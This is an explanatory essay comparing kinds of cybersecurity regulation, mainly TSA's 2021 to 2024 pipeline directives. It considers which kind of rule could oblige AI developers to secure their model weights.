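# Prescriptive and performance-based cybersecurity rules, and which could protect AI model weights

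## Model weights and the four ways to write a security rule

Cybersecurity regulation legally requires companies to protect their computer systems and the data on them. A regulator can name the controls a company must install, or set a result and leave the method to the company. It can also order the company to write its own security plan and hold the company to it. US agencies have tried these approaches on pipelines, banks and chemical plants. A government that wanted AI developers to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would face the same choice.

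Which kind of rule could protect AI model weights depends largely on whether an inspector can measure the result. Officials and companies often call rules "performance-based" even when no one measures performance, and opponents of regulation call almost anything they dislike "prescriptive." This section therefore starts by defining these terms and model weights.

### What model weights are

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model.

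Model weights are easier to steal in one go than most valuable company secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which form a single digital artifact, with a developer's know-how, which sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads and can partly leak in a short conversation. Having one thing to lock up helps the defender, but it also means that one successful theft takes all of the weights.

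A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file untouched, so the developer may never notice, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of RAND's work. Even a developer that noticed could do little, because it cannot alter the thief's copy, and the filters and account bans on its own servers have no effect on a model running on the thief's. By contrast, a company can change a leaked password or restore a service after an attack. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, which Dempsey (2022) recounts in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, took a 5,500-mile pipeline system offline for nearly a week before service resumed.

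A defence that stops a criminal gang may do little against a foreign intelligence service, so people usually discuss the protection of weights in terms of security levels. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises the RAND report, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, the RAND team described attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to heavily resourced state operations and defined five corresponding security levels. A legal duty based on such levels would need to specify which level a developer must reach and how an inspector could verify it.

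### Means or ends, specific or general

Jason Healey's *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?* (2023) proposed a two-by-two grid for sorting security rules. Healey, a Columbia University researcher who had worked in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, based the grid on the work of Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania law professor. Coglianese has written for two decades about how regulators choose among types of rules.

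One side of the grid separates ends from means. Ends are the outcomes the regulator ultimately cares about. Healey's example is the US limit on dirt in ground allspice, which allows no more than 30 insect fragments or one rodent hair in ten grams. Means are the behaviours, processes or technologies a regulator requires as a proxy for those outcomes, such as the round-the-clock cyber incident response team that chemical plants must keep.

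Rules can also be specific or general, which Healey calls micro and macro. US pipeline guidance calls for operators to review at least every 12 months which of their computer assets are critical. A comparable provision for chemical plants calls only for an inventory of critical systems. Both provisions concern means, but the pipeline one leaves much less room for argument about what it requires.

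| | Means: what the company does | Ends: what the company achieves |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | Prescriptive: install the most urgent patches within 15 days | Performance-based: resume clearing trades within two hours |
| **General** | Management-based: write an incident-response plan | Principles-based: mitigate incidents in a timely manner |

The label "prescriptive" in the top left corner follows ordinary usage more than Healey's. He calls the whole top row "rules-based". Dempsey, a lecturer at Berkeley's law school, uses "prescriptive" for rules that mandate a particular technology or other solution.

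A **prescriptive rule** names the required control or action. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees US pipeline security, ordered operators to install software patches by fixed deadlines. If a flaw had a "Critical" severity score and appeared in the federal catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, the patch "must be installed within 15 days of its availability". Operators had 30 days to install all other patches. TSA has since replaced the clause.

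Healey sees merit in this kind of rule for companies with weaker security teams, because they don't have to guess what the regulator expects. One chief information security officer told him that companies may not want specific rules but their security officers do, since a clear rule gives them something to point to when prosecutors ask questions. The drawback is that someone outside the company decides what matters most. A flaw ranked as critical in the catalogue may pose little danger to an operator with other defences around it. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known vulnerabilities, and an operator that meets every deadline may have no staff left to deal with a worse problem.

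A **performance-based rule**, also called "outcome-based", sets a measurable result and leaves the method open. Healey's cybersecurity example is the *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices*, which three US financial regulators (the Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC) published in April 2003 with the September 11 attacks in mind. The regulators asked the core organisations that clear and settle trades to be able to resume work on the same business day, "with the overall goal of achieving recovery and resumption within two hours". A firm could test itself by timing its recovery. The regulators prescribed no technology and no minimum distance between a firm's main and back-up sites.

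The agencies published the two-hour recovery goal as guidance, so Healey slightly overstates it by describing it as something firms had to achieve. The agencies added that recovery objectives were not "hard and fast deadlines" for every emergency, and by 2020 regulators were asking boards to set their own tolerance for disruption. The goal is still about the best example available, and Healey thinks recovery time is one of the few things in cybersecurity that anyone can measure easily. People can record when an outage starts and ends, but the theft of a file has no recovery to time, so this measure is no use for weights.

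A **management-based rule** requires a company to assess its risks, write a plan and follow it, but does not specify the controls or a measured result. TSA's pipeline directive of July 2021 included such a rule alongside its patch deadlines. It required each operator to develop a "Cybersecurity Contingency/Response Plan" to reduce the risk that an incident would disrupt its operations. Because a single order can contain several kinds of rule, it is safer to classify clauses than whole regulations.

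In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explained why a regulator would require only a plan. They divided a company's work into planning, acting and output, and matched a kind of rule to each stage. Management-based rules control the company's planning, technology-based rules (roughly the prescriptive kind) control how it acts, and performance-based rules control its output.

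Meat inspection was one of their cases. US inspectors had checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture ordered each plant to chart its process, find the points where it could control a hazard, set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits and record what it did when something exceeded them. Inspectors could then read the plan and the records and sample the meat, so they could still partly check the result.

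Coglianese and Lazer concluded that such rules work best where companies differ from one another and the regulator has trouble observing the output. Cybersecurity meets at least the second condition. The weakness of these rules is that a company can follow its plan and the plan can still be bad. A 2018 National Academies study of high-hazard industries, which Dempsey quotes, warned that requiring management activities gives no assurance that they reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

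A **principles-based rule** states a broad goal without a measure. For example, the Cyber Risk Profile, a framework for the finance sector, states: "The organization mitigates cybersecurity incidents in a timely manner." It also asks for tools and processes that ensure timely detection. Healey puts the requirement for tools under management, because it concerns what the firm has in place, and the mitigation sentence under principles, because it concerns what the firm achieves. Neither gives a time limit. A firm might think it did exceptionally well to contain an incident in eight hours, and then be fined by a regulator who expected two.

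Principles last longer than specific rules, and regulators in different countries agree on them more easily. Healey recommends principles for finance, where companies have experienced compliance staff and regulators have the people to supervise those companies closely. He says principles do not work without that supervision and enforcement after the fact.

### Why a patch deadline counts as prescriptive

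Pipeline operators criticized the 2021 patch deadlines as too prescriptive, and critics called for performance-based rules instead. Healey found this ironic. He considered the deadline "one of the most performance-based cyber regulations ever" because it was specific and anyone could measure compliance. He concluded that the critics had actually wanted management-based or principles-based rules.

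Healey is probably right about what the critics wanted. Dempsey judged that the replacement TSA issued in 2022, labeled "performance-based", was mainly management-based. Healey's claim about the deadline is weaker, and his own scheme counts against it. He defines performance-based rules by the outcomes that are the regulator's ultimate concern. TSA's ultimate concern was that pipelines keep running and attackers stay out, and a patch is a proxy for that. Columbia SIPA's *Comments on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023), an earlier version of the argument that Healey's school sent to the White House, gives the full grid with examples and puts a rule to patch every known exploited flaw on public-facing systems in the column for means.

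Healey's view has some support. Coglianese and Lazer allow a performance standard to use a proxy for the social outcome, and a patched computer is arguably a state of the world that the operator may bring about however it likes. Patched systems have fewer usable flaws, which means fewer break-ins, which keeps fuel flowing. Each step is an end for the one before it and a means to the next, so which step to treat as the outcome is partly a matter of choice.

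To tell a prescriptive rule from a performance-based one, it helps to ask whether a company can comply fully and still suffer the harm the rule is meant to prevent. An operator that installs every patch on day 14 has complied even if someone with a stolen password then takes control of its network. A clearing firm that takes a full day to recover has missed the two-hour goal, however modern its equipment. The patch deadline measures the company's diligence, while the recovery goal measures at least part of its security. From here on, a deadline for installing a control therefore counts as prescriptive, even if an inspector can check it exactly, and only a rule that requires a measured security result counts as performance-based.

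### The child-resistant cap

Medicine bottles are subject to a performance standard that works, and Dempsey uses the example to show how far cybersecurity rules fall short of one.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires child-resistant packaging for aspirin, prescription drugs and a long list of household chemicals. *Poison Prevention Packaging*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the test, which uses children aged 42 to 51 months. An adult seats them in pairs somewhere familiar and gives them identical packages to open. After five minutes, the adult shows any child who has failed how to open the package, tells the children they may use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. A reclosable package passes if at least 85 percent of the children fail to open it in the first five minutes and at least 80 percent fail over the full ten.

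With a panel of 200 children, that means a cap passes the first five minutes with up to 30 openings and fails with 31 or more. The older version of the test, described in the Federal Register (1995), always required 200 children. Testers now start with 50. A cap with three or fewer openings in the first five minutes passes that period, and one with 11 or more fails. If the result falls in between, testers add another group of 50, up to a total of 200.

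The Commission may not prescribe package designs, so manufacturers can use any mechanism. According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, anyone may run the test if they follow the protocol. The package must also pass a second test, in which at least 90 percent of a panel of older adults can open it. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could pass the children's test by gluing the cap shut.

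The rule specifies who must fail to open the bottle, how long they may try and how many may succeed, and it gives a test procedure that should produce the same result whoever runs it. By setting the figure at 85 percent, the regulator also accepts that some children will open the bottle. Dempsey writes that nobody seems prepared to adopt a security rule that says "prevent unauthorized access by 85 percent of attackers."

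Reluctance is only part of the problem. A panel of children can test a child-resistant cap because they resemble the children at home, and neither group studies the cap beforehand. A regulator cannot recruit 200 foreign intelligence officers, and actual attackers would change their methods once they knew what the test covered. A precise test can go wrong even without such an adversary, because the company being tested has an interest in the outcome. Volkswagen, for example, built a device into its cars to defeat emissions tests.

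### Why agencies like the performance label

US presidents have told agencies to prefer performance objectives since at least 1993, when President Clinton issued an executive order directing regulators, "to the extent feasible," to "specify performance objectives" rather than how companies must comply. Dempsey traces the preference through a 2003 circular under George W. Bush and a 2011 order from Barack Obama, and notes that Joe Biden reaffirmed the Clinton and Obama orders. Congress has also told agencies to favour performance criteria over design criteria where appropriate. The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy explicitly called for performance-based rules.

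An agency under that instruction has a reason to describe any flexible rule as performance-based, which may account for some of the confusion. The National Academies study found that people often applied the label to management-based rules with no measure of performance. But the instruction in Clinton's order applies only "to the extent feasible", so it doesn't stop an agency from naming controls or requiring plans where nobody can measure the result.

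An agency can also use different kinds of rule within one subject. Dempsey gives the example of another US regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which regulates the physical safety of pipelines. All steel pipe corrodes, and applying a low-voltage current to the metal is an established remedy, so the agency requires it. Excess pressure can burst a pipe, but many combinations of steel, wall thickness and fabrication will prevent that, so the agency gives a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the combination. The danger from ploughs and excavators depends on what lies above each stretch of pipe, so each operator has to write and carry out its own programme for preventing damage, which may use patrols in some places and protective casings or warnings to residents in others.

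## The 2021 pipeline directive and why operators could not follow it

Before May 2021, TSA gave pipeline companies only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. It had issued them since 2002, most recently updating them in April 2021, with a statement that the document "does not impose requirements on any person or company". Dempsey (2021), in *Regulatory Alchemy*, saw this as typical of US policy, since administrations had for decades relied on voluntary standards and "public-private partnership", which he called code for not regulating.

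### The Colonial Pipeline attack and the first directive

Ransomware is software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. In early May 2021 criminals used it against Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. Urgent Communications' *TSA issues second directive for pipeline operators amid China concerns* attributed the attack to DarkSide, a group linked to Russia. At a Senate hearing that July, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, deputy transportation secretary Polly Trottenberg said the attackers got in through an outdated profile on the company's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff log in from outside. The profile lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. She added that criminals tend to exploit "fairly basic" weaknesses.

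The ransomware hit Colonial's office computers, and the company halted the pipeline as a precaution. According to *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022), a briefing by Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment, the six-day shutdown had limited direct impact. But drivers rushed to buy fuel, and many filling stations ran short.

TSA responded within three weeks with *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021), which took effect on 28 May. It covered only operators that TSA had notified that their systems were critical, about 100 systems in all. Operators had to report cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and appoint a coordinator reachable at any hour. They also had 30 days to compare their practices with the old guidelines and report any gaps, with a timetable for closing them. Dempsey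 noted that TSA had not expressly required them to carry out the fixes. TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, told senators that every operator had responded.

### What TSA ordered in July

TSA issued its second directive on 19 July 2021, and it took effect a week later. According to *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022), from TSA's parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the directive required operators to put specified protections in place, write a contingency and response plan, and have an outside party review the design of their systems every year. Most of the trouble came from the specified protections, for which TSA had drawn on guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and on recent CISA alerts.

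A US agency normally publishes a draft rule and invites comments before making it binding. TSA skipped this step under a law that lets it issue a directive without notice when its administrator decides that one is needed immediately to protect transport security. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials, including the secretaries of homeland security, transportation and defense, ratifies it. The board ratified this one on 17 August, which kept it in force until July 2022.

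TSA also kept the text secret. DHS had shared the contents of the May directive, but TSA classed the July one as "sensitive security information". A TSA spokesperson said that only people with "a need to know" would receive it (Nextgov, *TSA’s New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis*, 2021). The designated operators got copies, but Dragos says they faced restrictions on sharing them with contractors, equipment vendors and other government bodies. Operators often need a vendor's help to change a control system, so the secrecy made the work harder. It also kept outside engineers from pointing out mistakes in the text before the deadlines began to run.

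The protections applied to two kinds of computer. Information technology (IT) covers the office side, such as email, billing and remote logins. Operational technology (OT) runs the pipeline itself, and includes programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and start pumps. Dragos later published the protections as they stood after a December 2021 revision, which it describes as a slight one. These were the main ones:

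| Control | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Passwords | Reset every password on IT systems and on all OT equipment, including controllers |
| Multi-factor authentication | Ask people for a second proof of identity when they log in to IT or OT systems |
| Patches, IT | Install fixes for critical flaws that attackers already exploit within 15 days, and all others within 30 |
| Patches, OT | Test each fix within 35 days, then install it within another 35 |
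| Antivirus | Scan IT and OT systems every week |
| Passive DNS | Track which computer looked up which internet domain, and investigate domains that staff rarely visit |
| "Zero trust" | Block programs by default: disable macros in Microsoft Office files and let only software on an approved list run (application allowlisting) |

According to Dragos, the July directive gave operators 120 days to reset the passwords on OT equipment, which put that deadline in November 2021.

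Some of the instructions in the December version were highly detailed. Supervisors had to confirm verbally with every holder of a privileged account that the person still needed it, and to check again at least every 90 days. When someone who used a shared account left the company, the operator had seven days to change the password.

The 15-day patch deadline came in with the December revision. The July text cannot have contained it in that form, because TSA tied the deadline to the federal catalogue of exploited flaws, which CISA started only in November 2021. Operators probably had seven days under the July text. According to a TSA fact sheet quoted in SC Media's *Revisions to TSA pipeline cyber rules highlight delicate balance*, the agency had revised the directive to extend the time limit "for certain actions from 7 days to 15 days". TSA did not name the actions, but the patch deadline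 is the only 15-day limit among the controls that Dragos printed.

TSA issued the revision on 17 December, after hearing from the industry and consulting CISA. DHS said the revision aimed to give operators flexibility while making sure they met the requirements in a "uniform and operationally safe manner". TSA kept the revised text secret too.

### Office controls on industrial machines

Pipeline equipment is harder to interrupt for a patch than an office laptop, which a company can update overnight. Padraic O'Reilly, co-founder of the security company CyberSaint, told SC Media that many operators have no backup to run while a critical system is off for an update. Operators also test control systems at length before putting them into service, and a later change can involve the vendor, the integrator and outside contractors. Dragos explains that operators often make such changes during scheduled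 maintenance windows or shutdowns. A deadline that runs from the release of a patch will often pass before the next scheduled window or shutdown.

Morgan Lewis' *Emergency Cybersecurity Regulations in the Pipeline Industry* (2021), a law firm's newsletter, noted that several of the deadlines fell in the colder months. Gas utilities avoid taking equipment out of service in midwinter, when homes need heat. Operators also needed new equipment to meet some of the requirements, and supply chains were badly strained in 2021.

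Other controls conflicted with the design of the devices. Many controllers run only the manufacturer's own software, so an operator cannot install an antivirus program on them or scan them weekly. Adding a second proof of identity to a logic controller can be "quite tough", according to O'Reilly. Dragos warned that common forensic tools, which investigators use to gather information after a break-in, can damage or disrupt industrial equipment.

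TSA's password reset order was sensible for IT systems, where it named remote access and VPNs, which were close to Colonial's own weakness. For OT systems, TSA demanded new passwords on all equipment, but some controllers don't allow password changes. On others, the change can interrupt whatever the controller is running, and Dragos describes "significant disruptions and safety issues". An operator might have both kinds of controller spread over hundreds of miles of pipe, with 120 days to deal with them all and a deadline at the start of the heating season.

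That operator could ask TSA to accept an alternative measure that would achieve the same purpose. TSA has not published these requests, but Dragos' advice to its customers gives an idea of what a reasonable one might have proposed. Dragos recommended concentrating on devices at the perimeter of the control network, because the equipment inside often cannot be made as secure. It also recommended resetting passwords on existing equipment at the next scheduled downtime or when the operator replaces the equipment.

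By December the directive mentioned substitutes that TSA had approved for systems where a password reset was "not technically feasible". If equipment did not permit password resets at all, the operator had to give TSA a plan and a timetable for replacing it. Senator Marsha Blackburn had raised the problem of replacement at the July hearing, saying that pipeline owners in Tennessee had told her they might have to replace thousands of pieces of equipment across the country.

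The complaint about patches was weaker, at least after December. TSA's text explicitly allowed an operator that couldn't install an OT patch to put it on a list with its reasons. The weekly antivirus scan requirement had no such written exception, so an operator with devices it couldn't scan had to go to TSA.

An AI developer would face less of this problem because model weights sit mostly on servers, which can take patches, scans and new passwords. Even so, a company in the middle of a long training run might also dislike having to restart its machines within 15 days. A regulator writing rules for AI developers could still repeat TSA's mistake of taking controls that work in one setting and applying them to another without first asking the people who run the equipment.

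### More than 380 requests

By mid-2022 TSA had received more than 380 requests for alternative measures, an average of nearly four for each of the roughly 100 critical systems. It had to set up what it called a surge team of cyber experts, policy writers and lawyers to process them.

It is less clear how many requests TSA had dealt with. Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives*, working from the same fact sheet as SC Media, reported that the agency had processed 41 of the 380. The sentence SC Media quoted from the sheet is narrower, stating only that TSA closed 41 requests by changing the time limit from seven days to 15. The fact that one edit settled 41 requests suggests the time limit had been a common complaint, and sending out a draft for comment would probably have caught it.

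TSA had few people for this work. Pekoske told the Senate in July 2021 that 39 employees worked on pipeline security, in addition to inspectors. Fewer worked specifically on pipeline cybersecurity, with five in 2019 and just over 20 by mid-2022, when the agency was asking for 13 more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still pressing TSA in 2021 about incomplete information in its pipeline risk assessments. "TSA was not necessarily equipped for this, they just weren't," O'Reilly said. He thought the agency should have drawn more on the Department of Energy and CISA, which knew more about industrial equipment.

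A common argument for prescriptive rules is that they are easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether the control is there. But on pipelines, TSA also had to review requests for exceptions. For each one, its staff had to judge whether an alternative on a particular stretch of pipeline was as good as the required control, which takes the same engineering knowledge as judging a security plan. Because sites differed so much, TSA had moved much of the way towards reviewing plans one by one, although its directive was still written as a checklist.

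### How bad was it?

Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, told Politico in March 2022 that TSA had "screwed this up" in "every sense", a remark repeated in The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*. Ron Fabela of SynSaber, another such firm, called the directive "an alphabet soup of buzzwords". Both men had expertise, but they also had an interest in the outcome, because they sell advice or products to the companies TSA was regulating and Lee's firm carried out design reviews for operators subject to the directive.

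Trade associations had written to Pekoske in the summer of 2021 about the deadlines and how TSA had developed the directive. On 28 October a group of senators asked the DHS inspector general to examine the basis for the requirements, how TSA had consulted the industry and why it had withheld drafts from Congress. Morgan Lewis also complained that TSA had defined IT and OT so broadly that some operators could not tell which systems the directive covered, especially where office and field systems depended on each other. Some companies also had equipment that served both gas and electricity and already came under separate federal rules for the power grid.

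Tech Newsday's *Republican Senators Slam New TSA Cybersecurity Regulations* (2021) covers objections to TSA's rail and aviation rules, not the pipeline directive. In October 2021, Roger Wicker, John Thune and three other senators argued that TSA should not use emergency powers "absent an immediate threat", and that "prescriptive requirements" could make companies less secure by limiting how they respond to new attacks. They asked for performance standards instead.

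The rail directives that TSA issued in December 2021 left out most of what pipeline operators had objected to. They required railways to appoint a coordinator, report incidents, assess their own vulnerabilities and write a response plan, but did not list technical controls, and TSA published the text. DHS defended the urgency by citing attacks on transit systems, including an April 2021 breach of New York's transit agency by hackers with suspected links to the Chinese government. Those attacks are evidence against the claim that there was no threat, but a general threat to railways is a weaker reason to skip public comment than a fuel shortage.

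TSA had a stronger case for speed with pipelines. It had spent almost two decades on voluntary guidelines, and Colonial had still left an old VPN profile open without a second login check. On the day DHS announced the directive, the FBI and CISA disclosed that intruders had targeted 23 gas pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013, according to Industrial Cyber's *New directive shows U.S. is taking pipeline cybersecurity requirements seriously*. Pekoske said that many of the measures were basic hygiene, that TSA had used the best data it had at the time, and that any company that found a requirement unworkable could propose another way to meet it. "It's not a varying degree of security, it's a security standard," he told the senators. Morgan Lewis, whose clients had to comply, saw a benefit, because a binding minimum helps security staff win budget arguments they used to lose.

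There is also some evidence that operators overstated the danger. They could opt out of a requirement if they thought it would create a safety problem or risk interrupting the pipeline. TSA said in mid-2022 that it had received fewer than ten warnings of possible future disruption, that the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration had upheld none of them, and that no operator had reported an actual disruption. TSA was defending its own directive, and its figures can't show what would have happened if everyone had followed the text exactly, because operators with the most awkward equipment had good reason to ask for an alternative measure first. But the figures suggest that the directive was mostly impractical rather than dangerous.

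Speed was easier to justify for the office systems than for the controllers. The attackers had come in on the office side, where password resets and a second login check are quick and well understood fixes. TSA could have ordered those at once and taken a few months to consult on control systems. Its haste there gained little, because operators spent the time writing requests instead. By July 2022 the agency had largely conceded the point. When Pekoske announced a replacement, which TSA (2022) described as performance-based, he said, "We recognize that every company is different" (quoted in FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines*).

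## The 2022 rewrite and what TSA now inspects

The replacement, Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02C, took effect on 27 July 2022. TSA published the text online this time, so operators could show it to contractors and equipment vendors. DHS described the new directive as "more performance-based and less prescriptive" than the original. TSA kept most of the old subjects, such as passwords, patches and monitoring, but left most of the details to each operator.

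### What changed

Most of the differences below come from Dempsey, who compared the old and new requirements in October 2022.

| | 2021 directive | July 2022 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All IT and OT systems | Only "critical cyber systems" |
| Passwords | Reset all IT passwords by 25 August 2021 and all OT passwords by 23 November | Set a schedule for resets, and document other protections where the operator will not follow it |
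| Patches | Fixed deadlines: 15 or 30 days for IT, up to 70 for OT | The operator's own timetable, based on risk |
| Scanning | Weekly antivirus scans | Continuous monitoring and detection |
| Allowlisting | Let only approved programs run | No mention of allowlisting, but a duty to block unauthorised code |

The narrower scope probably saved operators the most work. The 2021 rules set the same password deadline for a laptop in the accounts department as for the server that scheduled fuel deliveries. The 2022 version covers only critical systems, meaning those whose compromise could disrupt operations. That definition is still broad, and would probably have included some of Colonial's office computers, since the company stopped its pipeline after attackers hit them.

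A definition based on disruption would not suit AI developers, because a thief can copy model weights without disrupting anything. A regulator who borrowed TSA's wording could leave out the servers where the weights are stored.

TSA replaced two password deadlines with a requirement that operators have a schedule. Ron Fabela of SynSaber, who had mocked the old directive's buzzwords, told SecurityWeek that TSA had gone from ordering a complete reset of OT passwords to issuing a directive that "simply requires a plan" with a reset schedule. An operator whose controllers cannot accept new passwords no longer needs a special exemption, but must instead write down how it will protect them and by when.

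Patching works in a similar way. The operator ranks patches by how critical they are, sets a timetable for each rank and gives priority to flaws in the federal catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. If a patch would badly disrupt a control system, the operator must describe how it will address the remaining risk.

The change to allowlisting came closest to replacing a required method with a required result. TSA had told operators to let only approved programs run, and now told them to stop unauthorised ones from running. Operators may still use an approved list to do that, and many probably will, but TSA no longer requires one. TSA also dropped its explicit demands for "zero trust" and passive DNS. But the logging requirements arguably became stricter, since operators now had to collect and analyse activity data continuously.

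The first of the four "critical security outcomes" that DHS listed for the new directive was separating the office network from the pipeline's control network, so that the control systems should be able to keep running safely if an attacker takes over the office side. DHS wrote that the directive kept the objectives of earlier versions, so the idea was probably not new in 2022. TSA's *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (2024) contains the full text of a later version, which requires operators to list every external connection to the control network and every way the two networks depend on each other. Operators must also divide their systems into zones, prevent unauthorised traffic between the zones and have a way to cut off the control systems in an emergency.

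### From the plan to the inspection

The operator first identifies its own critical systems. TSA can disagree, ask how the operator chose them and, after consulting the operator, add others. Under the 2024 text, an operator that thinks it has no critical systems must tell TSA so in writing within 60 days.

The operator then writes a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan, which describes the controls the operator uses or will use to meet each requirement and when they will be in place. Suppose an operator has 400 controllers at its pumping stations and 50 of them cannot accept new passwords. It might commit to resetting the passwords on the other 350 during next year's maintenance shutdowns and putting firewalls in front of the 50 that cannot accept new ones by March.

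Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022), a law firm's client briefing, gave 25 October 2022 as the due date for the first plans. TSA set itself no deadline for reviewing them, and each operator had to keep following the old rules until TSA approved its plan. According to another law firm, Bracewell (2022), TSA attached the previous version to the new directive for this purpose, and any alternative measures it had already accepted stayed in force. An operator that wanted to escape the patch deadlines therefore had good reason to submit a plan TSA could approve quickly, but could do nothing if TSA was slow.

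The first plans often needed several rounds of revision, according to TSA's (2026) statement to the White House budget office, which must approve the paperwork that agencies require from companies. Three pipeline companies that took part in a review of the process generally reported that operators had been confused about what TSA required and how much detail it wanted. In 2021, by contrast, operators had complained that TSA was too prescriptive. TSA resolved the problems in meetings with individual operators, and by July 2024 every operator then on its list had an approved plan.

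After approval, the operator must carry out everything in the plan on the plan's schedule. If an inspector visits the example operator in April, an old password on a controller with a shutdown due in June is not a violation, but the absence of one of the firewalls promised for March is.

The directive is mostly management-based, but an approved plan works like a set of prescriptive rules for one company, and an inspector can check it much as they would the 2021 deadlines. In its statement, TSA describes the plan as an "agreed upon standard" that takes subjectivity out of inspections. That is true of the inspection itself, but TSA now has to judge whether the plan is good enough when it approves it. It budgets 32 staff hours a year per operator for reviewing plans.

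Under the old directive, TSA made such judgements one request at a time, but the rule itself now allows some substitutes. The 2024 text, for instance, lets an operator replace multi-factor authentication with other controls that reduce risk by a comparable amount. The operator explains its choice in the plan, so TSA can consider all of a company's substitutes together.

Under the 2024 text, an operator that makes a permanent change to the measures in its plan has until 50 days after the change takes effect to ask TSA to amend the plan, so it can fix a weakness before filing the request. A change is permanent if the operator means to keep it for 45 days or more. TSA may approve the amendment if the new measure still gives the level of security the directive requires.

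Inspectors can ask for firewall rules, network diagrams, log files, an inventory of equipment and software, and a recording of up to 24 hours of network traffic. The recording could reveal problems that the written rules don't show, such as a technician's forgotten connection that bypasses the firewall. TSA estimates that an inspection takes two inspectors 24 hours each.

Besides the implementation plan, each operator must submit an assessment plan describing how it will check that its measures work. The first was due within 60 days after TSA approved the implementation plan, and the operator must now submit a new one every year for TSA's approval. The operator must assess at least a third of its measures each year and all of them over three years. Until 2024 the yearly minimum was 30 percent, which adds up to only 90 percent over three years, and TSA corrected it after operators asked for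 clarification.

The operator must also review its network design every two years, using traffic and log data to look for weak points. TSA's 2021 directive required such a review every year by an outside party, but the 2024 text does not specify an outside reviewer.

Unlike the 2021 directive, the current one is public, but TSA treats operators' plans, test results and reports as sensitive security information. Outside engineers can therefore point out mistakes in the directive but cannot check whether a particular operator has promised enough.

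### Dempsey's objection

Dempsey argued that the new directive was not performance-based, because TSA had no way of measuring how well the controls performed. In his view, a performance-based rule works only if the agency can specify a level of performance, measure it and enforce it. He found no specified level of performance in the directive's main clauses.

Operators must, for example, adopt controls to "prevent unauthorized access" to critical systems. Taken literally, this would require them to keep out every attacker, however skilled. That is impossible and presumably not what TSA meant, but TSA did not say how much less would be enough. Operators must also "reduce the risk" that attackers exploit unpatched systems, again by an unspecified amount. Where an operator leaves old passwords in place, it must document other protections, but TSA set no standard for how well those must work.

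Dempsey allowed one possible exception, the duty to stop unauthorised code from running, which states a result that someone could in principle test. But he worried that "unauthorized code" was too vague.

Dempsey wrote that an inspector can establish that a control exists, but this easily becomes a yes-or-no question about whether a policy is on file. The policy may be poor, or staff may ignore it. He also thought the label "performance-based" did some harm, because it leads people to assume that the government holds companies to results such as fewer incidents, when nobody checks those results.

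Dempsey also criticized the directive's content. By his count it had 36 controls, compared with 110 in the NIST standard for government contractors' systems, and some of the gaps were odd. TSA had left out employee training and supplier security. It did not expressly tell operators to base their plans on a risk assessment, as most comparable frameworks do, or specifically require an equipment inventory. Under the 2024 text, inspectors may ask to see an inventory, but no clause requires operators to make one. Dempsey saw the list of controls as the outcome of a negotiation with industry, and he warned the government not to assume that the controls an industry will accept are a complete set.

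Dempsey accepted that much of cybersecurity has to be management-based, and he was not asking TSA to return to its 2021 approach. He wanted regulators to add plain technical requirements where those work best. One example was a clause in the government's draft cybersecurity goals for critical infrastructure, under which a system should lock an account after five or fewer failed logins.

DHS, by contrast, argued that operators could pick the measures that suited their systems and adopt new technology as threats changed, but still had to achieve the four outcomes. In TSA (2022), which announced the new directive, Pekoske said that monitoring and auditing would assess "achievement of the needed cybersecurity outcomes."

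Most of these outcomes are activities. Besides separating the networks, they consist of putting access controls in place, monitoring, and patching promptly. An operator can do all of these and still let an attacker in, so by the test applied earlier to the patch deadline, they are means rather than outcomes.

Network separation is the best candidate for a real performance standard. An operator could disconnect its office network for a day and see whether fuel kept flowing. TSA could have required that test and set a minimum flow, which an inspector could have checked on a meter. Colonial would arguably have failed it in 2021. But the 2024 text requires operators to adopt policies and controls "designed to prevent" disruption, so an inspector can only judge the design.

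### Compulsory testing from 2023

TSA moved somewhat closer to Dempsey's position when it renewed the directive as 02D in July 2023. The 2022 version already required operators to have a programme for assessing their defences. TSA (2023) added annual reporting of the results and the three-year limit for assessing every measure.

Operators also had to rehearse their response to an attack more thoroughly. Each yearly exercise must test at least two objectives of the operator's incident response plan and include the staff who would have to carry it out. In the 2024 text there are four objectives to choose from:

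- containing the infected machine
- isolating the infected part of the network
- keeping backups safe
- separating the office and control systems

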